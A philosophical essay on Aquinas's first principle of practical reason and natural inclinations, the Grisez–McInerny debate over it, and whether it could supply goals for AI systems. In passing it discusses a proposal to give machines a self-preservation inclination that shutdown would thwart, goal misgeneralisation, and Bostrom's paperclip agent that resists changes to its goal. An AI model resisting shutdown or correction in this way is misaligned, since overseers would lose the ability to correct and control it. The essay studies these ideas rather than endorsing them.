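# Aquinas's First Principle of Practical Reason and Natural Inclinations as a Basis for Artificial Agents' Goals

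## Aquinas on action and natural law, and how AI systems get goals

Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274) was an Italian Dominican friar and one of the most influential philosophers and theologians of the Middle Ages. His largest work, the *Summa Theologiae*, contains a theory of practical reason, which is reasoning about what to do rather than about what is the case. The theory is based on one principle, "good is to be done and pursued, and evil is to be avoided", which philosophers call the first principle of practical reason. The principle doesn't specify which things are good. Aquinas identifies particular goods from natural inclinations, the tendencies that a thing has because of the kind of thing it is. He finds that human beings are inclined to preserve their own existence, to have and raise children, to know the truth and to live in society.

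People who build artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. A system that acts with little supervision needs goals, and its makers need a way to choose them. Aquinas offers an ordered set of goals and an argument for why they are worth pursuing. He was writing about human beings, so whether his account could supply a machine's goals depends on which parts rest on human nature and which would hold for anything that acts.

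The first principle of practical reason and the natural inclinations come from article 2 of question 94 in the first half of the second part of the *Summa* (cited as "I-II 94.2"). Viola, in *Aquinas (On Natural Law)*, warns against reading Aquinas on law as a free-standing theory, because the questions on law serve a general account of human action. The vocabulary of that account therefore has to be explained before the principle and the inclinations.

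### Ends, goods and appetites

An end is that for the sake of which something acts. In *Man's Ultimate End*, the question that opens I-II, Aquinas begins with human beings and considers only what they do from deliberate will. A man who strokes his beard while thinking about something else is not performing a "human action" in the strict sense, because the stroking does not come from his reason and will. Deliberate actions always have an end, because the end is the object of the will as colour is the object of sight. The end comes first in intention and last in execution. For example, a patient wants to be well before the treatment starts but gets well only when it is over.

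Aquinas then extends the claim to everything that acts. He uses "agent" for whatever brings about a change, with or without a mind. He argues that an agent that did not tend toward a definite effect would not do one thing rather than another. Fire heats and does not cool, so it too tends toward a definite effect, and that effect has the character of an end.

In *Of Goodness In General*, Aquinas argues that a thing is good so far as it is desirable, and desirable so far as it is perfect, meaning complete as the kind of thing it is. This leads to the claim that good "has the nature of an end", because good is what all things desire, and an end is what a thing desires, moves towards and comes to rest in.

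Aquinas takes the formula "good is what all things desire" from Aristotle. In *God's Goodness*, he explains that whatever anything desires, it desires as a good, not that everything desires the same object. This covers bad choices as well. In *The Tendency to Good and the Will*, a question from a separate work on truth, his example is a man who fornicates. The man seeks a pleasure, which is a good to the senses, and does not seek the wrongness of the act. In this sense, an agent desires any goal as a good, whether or not the goal is admirable. "Good" still has some content, since what completes an oak differs from what completes a horse, but an agent can mistake what would complete it.

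"Desire" here translates the Latin *appetitus*, which covers any tendency towards something. Aquinas sorts appetites by the knowledge that goes with them, most compactly in an article that asks *Whether there is will in the angels?*

- Natural appetite needs no knowledge in the thing that has it. A stone falls, in Aquinas's physics, because heaviness belongs to its nature.
- Sensory appetite follows the perception of some particular good. An animal tastes something sweet and wants it.
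- The will follows understanding, and can want a thing because the person grasps it as good in general terms. A sick woman who swallows a bitter medicine finds nothing attractive in the taste; she understands that health is good and that the medicine leads to it.

Control over inclinations increases along the same scale. According to Aquinas, an animal that sees something attractive cannot help craving it. A rational being can incline to it or not, because it knows the end as an end and can judge how the means relate to that end.

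In *Man's Ultimate End*, Aquinas uses the example of an arrow to explain how something without knowledge can act for an end. The arrow flies to a definite target because an archer who knows the target sends it there. The target is the archer's end and, according to *That every Agent acts to some End*, a chapter of another work, also the end of the arrow's path. Beings with reason move themselves towards ends, while everything else is directed by some other mind. Aquinas holds that God directs nature as a whole, and *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way* treats the need for an intelligent director as the key premise of one of his arguments for God's existence.

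In *The Tendency to Good and the Will*, Aquinas contrasts the arrow with a stone. The archer only pushes the arrow and doesn't give it a tendency of its own to fly at targets, so Aquinas calls its motion violent. God directs the stone as the archer directs the arrow, but also gives it a form, its heaviness, as an inner principle that makes it fall. Its inclination is therefore natural.

### The argument of I-II 94.2

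The article asks whether natural law contains one precept or several, a precept being a direction of reason about what to do or avoid. In *On the Law*, Aquinas begins by comparing the role of natural law's precepts in practical reason to that of the first principles of proof in theoretical reason. Nobody proves either, because both are self-evident. A statement is self-evident in itself when its predicate belongs to the notion of its subject, but it is self-evident to a particular person only if that person knows what the terms mean. For example, everybody can see that a whole is greater than its part, but only someone who understands that angels have no bodies can see at once that an angel does not fill a place as a body does.

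The first notion anyone grasps is being, since to grasp anything is to grasp it as something that is. Being and its opposite are the basis of the first principle of theoretical reason, the principle of non-contradiction, which is that one cannot affirm and deny the same thing at the same time. Good is the first notion in practical reason, which is reason directed to action, because every agent acts for an end and an end has the character of a good. The notion of good as what all things desire is the basis of the first precept, that good is to be done and pursued and evil avoided.

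The parallel says something about how the principle works. Nobody deduces geometry from non-contradiction, yet no proof in geometry survives without it. Viola reads the first practical principle in the same way: it makes reason practical in the first place, and the other precepts do not follow from it by logical derivation. (Whether it is already a moral command is a matter of long dispute, in which the philosopher Germain Grisez took the negative side.)

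So the content has to come from somewhere else, and Aquinas finds it in the natural inclinations. Because good has the nature of an end, reason naturally grasps everything human beings are naturally inclined toward as good, and the contraries as evils. The precepts therefore follow the order of the inclinations, which he divides into three levels.

Humans share the first level of inclination with every substance, meaning everything that exists in its own right, including rocks and trees. Every substance strives to preserve its own being in accordance with its nature, and for humans this level covers whatever preserves life or wards off threats to it. The second level consists of more specific inclinations that humans share with other animals, to sexual union and the raising of offspring. Aquinas describes these as what "nature has taught to all animals", a phrase that the notes to an older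 English version, *Whether the natural law contains several precepts, or only one?*, trace to the Roman law books of the emperor Justinian. The third level is found only in beings with reason. Humans are inclined to know the truth about God and to live in society, so they should shun ignorance and avoid offending the people they have to live with.

Aquinas therefore answers the opening question by saying that natural law has many precepts, which share a single root. In a reply to an objection, he adds that the inclinations of every part of human nature, including bodily desire and anger, belong to natural law only so far as reason governs them.

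Aquinas grounds natural law in what he calls the eternal law, the divine wisdom that moves all things to their proper ends. He compares it to the plan in a craftsman's mind. All creatures have some imprint of the eternal law in their inclinations. Natural law is the special share that rational creatures have in it because they can understand their ends and direct themselves.

### Natural things and artefacts

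That comparison with a craftsman reflects a distinction that Aquinas inherited and that bears directly on machines. In his *Physics*, Aristotle divides things that exist by nature from things that exist by art. Animals, plants and the simple bodies have a source of motion and rest within themselves. A bed, considered as a bed, has none. It falls when dropped and rots in the damp because it is wood, while its shape, and with it the purpose of sleeping, comes from a carpenter. Aristotle reports an earlier thinker, Antiphon, as saying that if a buried wooden bed rotted and sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood and not a bed. Antiphon concluded that the real nature of a thing is its material. Aristotle thought that form has a better claim to be called a thing's nature, and pointed out that a man begets a man but a bed does not beget a bed. He still kept the distinction between natural and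 artificial things.

An artefact is a made thing whose purpose comes from its maker or user and not from its own nature. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, applies this to advanced AI. The silicon in a computer conducts electricity by its own nature, but nothing in silicon tends towards answering questions or serving customers. Designers, trainers and operators impose those ends. Fourie adds that an AI system is a layered artefact, with a trained model running on computing infrastructure made of chips and a company's service built around the model. Different people may impose different ends at different layers, and the ends can conflict.

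AI systems change themselves in ways that beds do not, since they learn and some can alter their own code, but on Aristotle's account this is not enough to make them natural things. A doctor who cures himself has the source of the cure within him, but not because he is a patient; he merely happens to be both doctor and patient. Aristotle allows that some products of art may likewise cause changes in themselves, though not in virtue of what they are. Self-change is a stronger objection to the claim that the makers of an AI system supply all of its ends, which depends on how training works.

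### How an AI system comes to pursue anything

A present-day AI system that answers questions or writes software is essentially a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose a training objective, which is a score, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights in small steps to improve that score. Nobody writes goals into the weights by hand. For a language model, the first score measures how well the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Later rounds of training reward answers that human raters or other models rate highly, or results that a program can verify, such as code that passes its tests.

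AI models can receive written instructions both in training and in use. Developers can write principles in ordinary language and train a model on them. Fourie mentions constitutional AI, a method in which a short list of principles guides an AI assistant that supervises other systems. Once the model is in use, a company and its customers add further instructions to the text it reads, for example to help with a bill and avoid other subjects. These instructions change what the model does on that occasion without changing its weights. An AI agent is a system that follows such an instruction over many steps. It chooses an action, such as searching the web or changing a file, and uses the result to choose the next one. Aquinas uses "agent" more broadly, to include things such as fire.

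Theorists often describe an agent's goals with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. A simple game-playing program may have something close to a utility function in its code, but a language model has none that an engineer could read. The training score shaped the model's weights, but the finished model does not necessarily calculate that score or aim at it, so the score should not be mistaken for the model's utility function.

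The finished model has learned dispositions that may match neither the training objective nor the instructions. Researchers divide this problem into outer alignment, which means choosing an objective that captures what the designers want, and inner alignment, which means getting the system to learn that objective.

Fourie draws on a 2022 classification by Pan and colleagues for failures of the first kind. Suppose a designer wants answers that are true and brief. The score may reward both qualities but give brevity far too much weight. It may measure something other than truth, such as whether readers found the answer convincing. Or it may measure truth properly, but only on school science and not on medicine. In each case the system can earn an excellent score while behaving in a way nobody wanted.

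The other failure can happen even with a faultless score. Suppose an agent learns to leave mazes in which the exit is always in the top right corner. In a maze with the exit elsewhere, it may still navigate competently to that corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skill in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Watching the agent during training could not have shown which goal it had learned, because both goals led to the same behaviour.

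Such a system fits awkwardly into Aquinas's pair of examples. Training gives the machine a tendency that persists without the trainers, which makes it more like the stone than the arrow. A follower of Aquinas can answer that God makes the stone what it is in giving it heaviness, whereas a trainer only rearranges material that already has a nature of its own. That answer probably justifies classifying AI as an artefact, but it does not support another claim in *The Tendency to Good and the Will*, that whatever one thing inclines another towards is what the first intends. The claim holds when God does the inclining, but human trainers can leave a machine with a tendency that none of them intended. An account of AI goals therefore has to allow for ends that come from the makers' work but are not the makers' own.

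### Two proposals

Someone who wants to draw a machine's goals from Aquinas could mean either of two things.

One proposal is to give the machine its own inclinations, modeled on human ones. It would tend to preserve itself, seek the truth, live cooperatively with others, and perhaps produce successors, each as something good for the machine. The other proposal is to direct the machine to the goods that humans are inclined to. It would then protect human life, help people raise their children and know the truth, and avoid damaging their society. Its own survival would matter only as far as it served people.

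The two proposals can lead to opposite behaviour from the same line of Aquinas, such as the one on the inclination to self-preservation. If an operator wants to switch the machine off, then under the first proposal the shutdown thwarts one of the machine's basic inclinations. Under the second, it thwarts nothing basic in the machine, and all that matters is whether people are better off with the machine running.

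Existing writing addresses both. *A Catholic Vision for Positive Futures with AI*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, belongs with the second. It sets out five values, attributes them to Aquinas as the basic outline of an ethics based on human nature, and connects them with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and technology companies' own AI principles. Molhoek's *Engineering Telos* comes nearer to the first. It takes Aquinas's inclinations as a framework and asks whether they would still be relevant to humans enhanced by technology. However, those enhanced humans start from a human nature, which a machine does not have. Tabaczek (2024), a Thomist at the Pontifical University of Saint Thomas Aquinas in Rome, questions whether categories made for human dispositions are right for an artefact, even if an AI system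 could have something like virtues. His doubt applies to any attempt to transfer such categories from humans to machines.

The two proposals therefore have to be defended differently. A defender of the first has to show that an artifact can have inclinations in Aquinas's sense, or something close enough for his argument to apply, and that it would be wise to build one that did. A defender of the second doesn't need to claim that the machine has inclinations, but has to show that human inclinations are a sound guide to human goods, and that developers can get a system to pursue those goods rather than something similar that scored well in training.

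## What the first principle says: a direction for all action or a moral command

"Good is to be done and pursued, and evil is to be avoided" sounds like a moral command, and generations of Aquinas's readers took it for one. On this imperative reading, the principle means "Do good and avoid evil", and people deduce the rest of morality from it. In *The First Principle of Practical Reason*, Grisez (1965) argued for a directive reading, in which Aquinas's principle points all deliberate action, including wrong action, towards some good and is not yet a moral command.

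Someone who accepts a moral command to avoid evil already has a reason not to steal. A thief could accept the first principle as a direction for all action and keep stealing, so that reading needs a further principle to establish moral requirements.

### The imperative reading

Grisez sets out the imperative reading as a procedure, with stealing as his example:

1. A person finds in his conscience the command "Do good and avoid evil", as if God had written it there.
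2. He compares a kind of action with human nature to see whether it fits. Stealing does not fit, so he judges that stealing is evil.
3. From "Avoid evil" and "Stealing is evil" he deduces "Avoid stealing".

"Good" and "evil" here refer only to the moral quality of actions. The command is the same whatever action the person is considering, so the person judges the action almost entirely by comparing it with human nature.

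Grisez says in a footnote that his summary is not meant to reflect any particular author, but he sends readers to *Man as Man*, an ethics textbook by the Jesuit Thomas Higgins, for a full presentation along these lines. He traces the approach back to Francisco Suárez (1548–1617), a Spanish Jesuit philosopher. According to Grisez, Suárez thought that actions are good or bad because they agree or disagree with nature, and that the obligation to do or avoid them comes from God's will.

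That account of Suárez is fair but incomplete. In his 1612 treatise on laws, he holds that God's will adds an obligation to the goodness or badness that acts already have, and he treats the wrongness of theft as a conclusion from principles. But he also counts several principles as self-evident, including that people should act justly and worship God. The procedure that derives every specific commandment from one premise is therefore cruder than his own view. In *The Principles of Natural Law*, McInerny (1980) accepted that such a caricature had circulated, but declined to discuss its supposed roots in Suárez.

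### Grisez's case from the text

In I-II 94.2, Aquinas compares the precepts of natural law, in the plural, to the axioms of a science. Grisez takes this as evidence that the precepts are not deduced from a single command, since several of them are self-evident, as axioms are.

Self-evident truths in this sense can be informative. Grisez's example is that rust is an oxide. Being an oxide is part of what rust is, but a child can recognise rust on metal without knowing that. By contrast, "stealing is wrong" is useless as a starting point if "stealing" just means taking property unjustly.

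The comparison with the principle of non-contradiction shows how one principle can come first without being the premise of the others. Non-contradiction serves as a premise only in arguments that refute a claim by drawing a contradiction from it. A geometer can't deduce the properties of triangles from it, because "being" doesn't name a definite kind of thing with its own properties, as "triangle" does. The principle requires only that whatever exists be something definite, which a triangle and a horse each are in their own way.

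Grisez argues that the practical principle works similarly. Anyone who acts has to pursue some good, but no particular good is required in every action. If "good" in the principle meant the object of one inclination, such as knowledge, then life and friendship would count as human goods only so far as they served knowledge. Because "good" isn't limited in this way, the object of each inclination can be a good in its own right.

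A bad decision can satisfy the first practical principle, as long as it aims at something the person can understand as worthwhile, just as the false statement "Whales are fish" doesn't violate the principle of non-contradiction. *Christian Moral Principles*, the first volume of Grisez's moral theology (1983), adds that the first practical principle does make a difference when a person discovers that what he is doing cannot achieve any good, because he then sees that it is pointless and stops.

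Aquinas draws this parallel himself, and it counts heavily against deducing everything from one command. It doesn't show that the first principle is non-moral, since a moral requirement could also underlie all the others without being their premise. To show that the principle is non-moral, Grisez relies on what Aquinas means by "good".

The familiar command "Do good and avoid evil" omits a verb from Aquinas's Latin, *bonum est faciendum et prosequendum*, "good is to be done *and pursued*." People do actions, but they pursue the ends for which they act, and the goods Aquinas lists, such as staying alive, raising children and knowing the truth, are ends. Grisez points out that these goods differ from morally good actions. Someone can save a life by a wrongful act, and the life is still a good. He also thinks that a principle about moral goodness alone would be circular, presumably because a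 person would need to know which actions are right before the principle could help identify them.

Aquinas seems to have been the first to include the verb "pursue" in the precept. Stephen of Tournai, writing around 1160, defined natural law as an inborn principle for doing good and avoiding evil, and did not mention pursuit. As far as Grisez could discover, nobody before Aquinas had formulated the first precept as he did.

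If "good" is understood this broadly, natural law is a source of action. Grisez argues that people could not begin to act as human beings without some grasp of ends as good. The imperative reading, which he rejects, suggests that people would have plenty to do without the law, and that the law only rules out some of their options. Grisez adds that Aquinas includes counsels in natural law as well as strict precepts. A counsel concerns an act that is good to do but not wrong to omit, such as giving up a free weekend to help a neighbour move house. Suárez knew this but chose to deal only with strict precepts.

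"Is to be done" also differs from the imperative "do". In Aquinas's account, an imperative combines a direction with a push from a will that already wants something. "Is to be done" is a gerundive, which can give the direction alone. Grisez concedes that Latin writers can use a gerundive as an imperative, so grammar does not settle the point. He argues instead that no act of will could come before the first principle, because people cannot want an end until they have grasped it as good.

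Grisez rejects God's will as the source of the push for a similar reason. People can know that good is to be pursued without knowing that God commands anything. "God wills this" gives a person no direction unless they already accept that what God wills should be done. Grisez allows that precepts of natural law also became imperatives when God issued them as commandments, but he thinks they were precepts before that.

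### A planned theft

Suppose a bookkeeper plans to move £5,000 from her employer's account to her own, to pay her son's school fees.

On the imperative reading, the first principle is a moral command, "Do good and avoid evil". Together with the judgement that theft is evil, it implies that a woman planning to steal money must not take it. She is reasoning practically when she works out which account to use and when the auditors are coming, but she is not reasoning from the first principle. It is relevant to her planning only as the rule she is breaking.

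On the directive reading, her planning does follow the first principle. Her son's education is a real good, and she is taking steps to secure it. If she learned that the school had closed, she would see no point in the transfer and might drop the plan. Grisez supports this reading with Aquinas's statement that every judgement of practical reason proceeds from naturally known principles. Wrongdoers make practical judgements, so they start from these principles too. Aquinas attributes mistakes in such judgements to the person's bad use of the principles, not to the principles themselves.

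Grisez raises a dilemma for the imperative reading. If the first principle of practical reason were "Do morally good acts", the bookkeeper's planning would not be practical reasoning. If her planning were practical reasoning but natural law still began with that command, some practical reasoning would fall outside natural law. Aquinas can't accept either result, because he treats the first principle of practical reason and the first precept of natural law as the same principle.

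However, the directive principle does not require her to leave the money alone. *Christian Moral Principles* therefore separates two phases of practical thinking. People first consider what they might do, and in this phase good and bad people use the same principles. They also have to consider what they ought to do, and Grisez formulated a first principle of morality for this phase. In substance, the principle is that people acting for human goods ought to choose only what is compatible with willing "integral human fulfillment", the fulfilment of all persons in all the basic human goods. A basic good is one that can be a person's ultimate reason for acting, such as life, knowledge or friendship.

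Grisez, Boyle and Finnis (1987), in *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*, describe integral human fulfilment as an ideal that human action cannot bring about. The first principle of morality therefore tests what a person is willing to choose rather than giving her a total to maximise. They place intermediate principles called "modes of responsibility", such as fairness, between this principle and particular decisions.

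The first principle of morality allows the bookkeeper to want an education for her son, but she goes wrong by leaving other people out of account. In a later paper, *Natural Law, God, Religion, and Human Fulfillment*, Grisez (2001) notes that emotions naturally draw people to benefit themselves and those they love. He says that the principles of practical reason alone cannot correct an unreasonable bias of this kind, so people need the Golden Rule. If the bookkeeper would object to an employee of hers doing the same, she has a reason to stop.

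Grisez thinks moral norms come from within practical reason. They are what it directs when people attend to all of its direction and don't let emotion cut part of it off. The bookkeeper's reason directs her towards goods in general, including her employer's, but she attends to that direction only where it favours her son.

Both readings therefore condemn the theft. Defenders of the imperative reading still have to explain in some other way how the bookkeeper plans so rationally, and defenders of the directive reading still have to find a first principle of morality outside I-II 94.2.

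The bookkeeper might take the money only to hurt an employer she hates, rather than to pay for a child's education. Grisez and colleagues had assumed that even a choice like this has its reason in some basic good, but they added a "second thought" just before publication. They now suspected that in some immoral choices the person only wants an effective way to satisfy a hostile feeling or other emotion, and uses the basic goods to rationalise the choice afterwards. They did not expect this to require much revision of their theory. But it does weaken the first principle, which would then guarantee that a wrongdoer acts for a purpose she can make sense of, but not that she acts for a real human good.

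### What Grisez kept and what he corrected

The first principle of morality belongs to Grisez's own theory, not to his commentary on Aquinas. In *A Contemporary Natural-Law Ethics*, Grisez (1989) recalls that he began by studying Aquinas on natural law in 1959 and modified what he found over the years. The bibliography to the 1987 paper lists only two works, including the 1965 article, as attempts to interpret Aquinas. Elsewhere, according to the bibliography, Grisez "freely parts company with Thomas, usually without saying so".

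Grisez also wrote in 2001 that the 1965 article still seemed sound to him except for its final two paragraphs. In the first, he had argued that human beings can act for a supernatural end, the heavenly happiness that Christians hope for, because the first principle is so open. In the second, he had said that people can choose to live either for the good itself or for some particular good. His correction appears to concern the ultimate end of human life, since he goes on to criticise Aquinas's account of it in the 2001 paper.

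The final paragraph also repeats that the first principle is not an imperative and cannot serve as a premise. Grisez probably didn't mean to take that back, because the same 2001 paper argues against any self-evident principle that moral good is to be done. According to *Explanations and Defenses of the Natural Law Theory*, a guide to his and his colleagues' writings, he still considered the article sound in 2010, except for some statements in its fifth part. Those statements were about matters on which he had come to think Aquinas was mistaken.

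### McInerny's objections

Ralph McInerny, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, agreed with much of this. He praised Grisez for treating natural law as more than a list of prohibitions and for recognising that people can live well in countless ways. He did not defend deduction from a single command either. In his account, the first precept directs people to their ultimate end, and the other precepts direct them to its constituents, such as life, offspring and truth. He objected to Grisez and to the legal philosopher John Finnis, who had adopted Grisez's interpretation in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980).

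McInerny thinks Grisez and Finnis separate facts from values too sharply when they deny that people can derive practical principles from facts about human nature. He offers the case of Joe, who weighs 250 pounds and ought to go on a diet. A critic might say that this inference needs the further premise that being overweight is unhealthy, but McInerny doubts that this premise is clearly either a fact or a value. He also argues that the precept to pursue knowledge rests on "Knowledge is good for man", which Grisez and Finnis treat as a theoretical truth.

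Finnis and Grisez (1981), in *The Basic Principles of Natural Law*, replied that McInerny had misunderstood their theory. They also objected that he had assumed his own interpretation of Aquinas was correct and judged theirs by it, and that he had mixed historical with philosophical criticism. Grisez later answered McInerny and others who derive practical principles from knowledge of human nature more directly. He argued that human nature comes first in reality, because knowledge is good for people only because of what people are, but that it is not what people know first. They learn what human nature is by seeing what human beings can do, including the goods for which they act.

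This answers the charge that Grisez separates morality from human nature. It doesn't affect Joe's case, since a doctor's knowledge that obesity is dangerous seems to guide action, and it isn't obvious that she first needs a separate premise in the gerundive.

McInerny also objected to the claim that the first principles come before morality. He pointed out that Aquinas groups them with the moral precepts in I-II 100.1. He suspected that Grisez wanted principles to cover the conduct of both good and bad people, and so had to "split the difference between moral and immoral".

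Grisez argues that the first principles don't include moral goodness. If it were self-evident that people should do moral good, they would have a natural inclination to it. That inclination would have to belong to the whole person, because moral goodness isn't the object of any single human capacity. A person whose whole self is inclined to moral goodness is virtuous, so people would be virtuous by nature, which they are not.

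This argument has a weakness as an interpretation of Aquinas. The 1965 article itself attributes to him the view that people have a natural inclination to act reasonably, with a corresponding self-evident precept. In the next article of the *Summa*, I-II 94.3, Aquinas says that to act according to reason is to act according to virtue. He evidently thought that people could have this inclination without being virtuous, just as they can be inclined to know the truth and still be ignorant. At least one of the self-evident precepts therefore looks moral, even if the first principle does not.

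McInerny's remaining objection was that Grisez and Finnis refuse to rank the basic goods, whereas Aquinas puts them in an order. Grisez and colleagues answer that there is no common measure by which one basic good could be better than another. That dispute depends on how people come to know the goods through their inclinations and doesn't affect what the first principle means.

McInerny cited Grisez's article from an abridged reprint that Grisez and colleagues later told critics not to use, because its editor had made unauthorised changes. But the passages McInerny quotes are the same in the original.

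### Johnstone and the first recognition of good

The theologian Brian Johnstone took up the relation between facts and values again in 1986. Grisez (1988) quotes his article at length in *The Structures of Practical Reason* before replying. Johnstone proposed that people first recognise the good in a theoretical statement, such as "X is a good for me", which expresses the fact that the good already attracts them. In his view the "ought" comes from that attraction, and people need not deduce it from an "is".

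Grisez asks what kind of attraction Johnstone means. If it is an act of will, it comes too late, because the will responds only to what a person has already understood as good. If it is something like hunger, Grisez agrees that people feel it before they reason about what to do, and that the feeling helps them form practical principles. But a statement about hunger is a statement of fact, and "Food is to be sought" does not follow from it, because the conclusion of a sound argument cannot contain something missing from its premises.

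Johnstone also suspected that Grisez's theory leaves practical reason with no standard of truth except agreement with itself. Grisez denies this. An ordinary statement is true if it matches something that exists, but a practical principle can't be true in this way because it concerns a fulfilment that nobody has yet achieved. Grisez holds that its truth lies in its relation to what human beings could become through their own actions, and that what they could become depends partly on their nature, not only on their reason.

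Grisez is right that nobody can validly deduce "is to be done" from premises that contain only "is". But this doesn't refute Johnstone, who had said that he was not offering a deduction. They disagree about whether a person who sees that something is good for her is already thinking practically. Johnstone thinks that she starts with a theoretical recognition, which becomes practical as she responds to it. Grisez thinks that recognising something as a good to pursue is practical from the start.

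### How far Aquinas's wording decides the dispute

Aquinas's wording in I-II 94.2 favours Grisez on two points. Aquinas writes of many self-evident precepts, so he cannot have meant that people deduce all the others from the first. He also explains "good" as what all things desire and gives life, offspring and truth as examples, so the word covers more than morally good action.

The imperative reading is still right that the commandment against stealing is a derived precept. McInerny quotes Finnis as saying that, for Aquinas, moral principles such as the Ten Commandments are conclusions from the self-evident principles, and that people need good judgement to reach them. Both readings accept that the precept is derived, but they disagree about what people derive it from.

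Aquinas does not settle whether the first principle, which uses "good" so broadly, is already moral. He calls it the first precept of *law* and holds that law binds, which supports a moral reading. His remark that mistaken practical judgements also start from the first principles supports Grisez's non-moral reading. The dispute is partly about words. McInerny himself suggests that precepts directing people to their end may be less properly moral than precepts about the means, and that Grisez and Finnis may have been making the same point.

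McInerny's account seems to imply that the bookkeeper violates the first principle itself when she takes the money, because on that account the principle directs her to her ultimate end, and theft is incompatible with that end. Grisez says only that bad action fulfils the principle "less perfectly" than good action. If he is right, someone who reasoned from the first principle alone could take the money without making any mistake that the principle would reveal.

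## Whether the first principle can give a machine an objective

The bookkeeper who planned the theft cared about her son before she began to reason, so she could apply "good is to be done and pursued" to a good she already had in mind. A newly designed machine has no such wants, and its designer might hope to get them from the principle. The designer could make the principle the machine's objective, rely on it as a description of how any agent reasons, or add it as a moral rule governing the machine's other objectives.

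*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a well-known imaginary machine that is a good test for all three. It is a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, and its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal. Bostrom thought well-meaning programmers might build such an agent by mistake, and that it would turn first the earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories.

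Suppose the agent still runs a single factory and is short of steel. It can buy enough wire for one million clips, or it can tear up a nearby railway line and make five million.

### Three uses of the principle

If the principle is the objective, the agent should prefer the action that achieves more good or less evil, but it can't identify that action from the principle alone. The designer would have to add a list of goods, a way to compare them when they conflict (for example, how many paperclips would outweigh a working railway) and a way to predict the results of each action. These additions would determine the choice, so deleting the principle would not change what the agent does. Grisez accepts a similar limit for human beings, saying that the precept cannot guide action by itself and that people also need natural inclination and faith.

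Instead of listing the goods, a designer could have the machine work them out. Bostrom suggests asking a superintelligence to estimate how people would have judged the possible outcomes if they had had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think. "Pursue good" would then have some content, but only because the designer had decided whose judgement to consult and how to improve it. The machine would also need a motive to act on the estimate. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence could surpass people in moral thinking, but he still leaves its original motivations to its designers.

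Using the principle as a description turns it from a precept into a theoretical statement. Grisez distinguishes the precept that good is to be pursued, which directs the person who grasps it, from the theoretical statement that agents necessarily act for ends. The statement can be true of an agent that has never considered it. He compares an agent's orientation towards its end to the solubility of sugar, which is a real property of the sugar even before it dissolves. By that standard, the paperclip agent has an end if its workings reliably steer it towards more clips.

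This description excludes very little. Grisez says that disregard for the first principle would make action dissolve into chaos. A machine that bent wire into clips and straightened it again, for no further purpose, might be an example. Buying wire and tearing up the railway both fit the description, so the designer still has to add a particular end and the ability to find means to it, and if that end is the number of clips, the agent tears up the railway.

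As a moral rule, the principle would work as a veto. The agent would plan for paperclips, and "Do good and avoid evil" would block any plan that involved wrongdoing. This seems to give the right answer, since most people would say that wrecking a railway is wrong and buying wire is not. On the imperative reading, however, the agent has to know several things before it can apply the rule:

- It has to know what it would be doing. The track belongs to someone who has not agreed to its removal, and trains run on it.
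- It has to know what human beings are and what harms them, because the imperative reading tests an action by comparing it with human nature. If the agent consulted its own construction instead, tearing up the track would fit perfectly well.
- It has to know what to do when every option involves some evil, including doing nothing, and how much good the rule requires. "Do good" might oblige it to stop making clips and repair the line.

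An agent could know all this and ignore it. Grisez imagines someone whose practical premise is "Pleasure is to be pursued". That person might conclude that he ought to avoid adultery without the conclusion affecting what he does. A machine could likewise label a plan wrong and still carry it out, so the designer has to give that verdict priority over the clip count. If neither of two plans is vetoed, the machine chooses between them by clip count.

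### Whether paperclips are good for the agent

If "good" means whatever the agent pursues, the paperclip agent formally satisfies the directive reading. It acts for an end, it wants steel only as a means, and it would leave the railway alone if it learned that it couldn't make clips from the rails. Grisez rejects this meaning of "good". He argues that if the word covered whatever anyone happened to want, there would be as many first principles as there are basic commitments, each the premise of a different system of rules. "Paperclips are to be made" would be one of these first principles.

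For Aquinas, the good of a thing is what completes it as the kind of thing it is. In *De veritate*, he says that whatever completes another thing is an end for it. Paperclips don't complete a paperclip-making agent in this way, because it is no closer to being a finished thing of its kind after a trillion clips than after the first.

Even if the agent's kind is "paperclip maker", making as many clips as possible does not necessarily perfect it. Cutting well perfects a knife, but a knife is an artefact, and its purpose comes from people who want some things cut and others left whole. People also want a limited number of paperclips, so a machine that turned the earth into clips would be a bad paperclip machine, as an oven that never stopped heating would be a bad oven. This argument fails if someone builds the machine because he wants the earth turned into clips. The machine would then serve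 its maker's purpose excellently, and we could condemn it only by a standard outside that purpose, such as human goods.

In *Of Goodness In General*, Aquinas also distinguishes what people desire for its own sake from what is merely useful, such as bitter medicine. A paperclip is useful because it holds papers together for someone. The agent treats paperclips as its final goal, so it keeps making them even when nobody is left to use them.

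### Willing something as good and the orthogonality thesis

On Aquinas's view, a human being who cared only about paperclips would be mistaken about what is good. In *The Objects of the Will*, another question of the *Summa*, he argues that a natural appetite, such as the stone's, tends towards something really good. The will can go wrong because a person only has to apprehend its object "under the concept of the good", whether or not that object is really good.

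This applies to a machine only if the machine has a similar apprehension. The paperclip agent might have a concept of good and wrongly include paperclips under it, in which case better knowledge could in principle correct it. Or it might select the plan with the highest clip count without judging that clips are good. It would then have made no mistake for knowledge to correct, and Aquinas's claim about the will would not apply to it. Its tendency wouldn't be a natural appetite either, because paperclips are not really good for the machine.

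Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends the possibility of such agents with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could in principle have "more or less any final goal", however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He pictures intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes on a graph, where each point is a possible agent. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

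The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which agents are possible and does not imply that every goal is equally easy to build in. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to make an AI that only counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay than one with human values. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues for a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. He includes both physically possible agents and theoretical ones too impractical to build.

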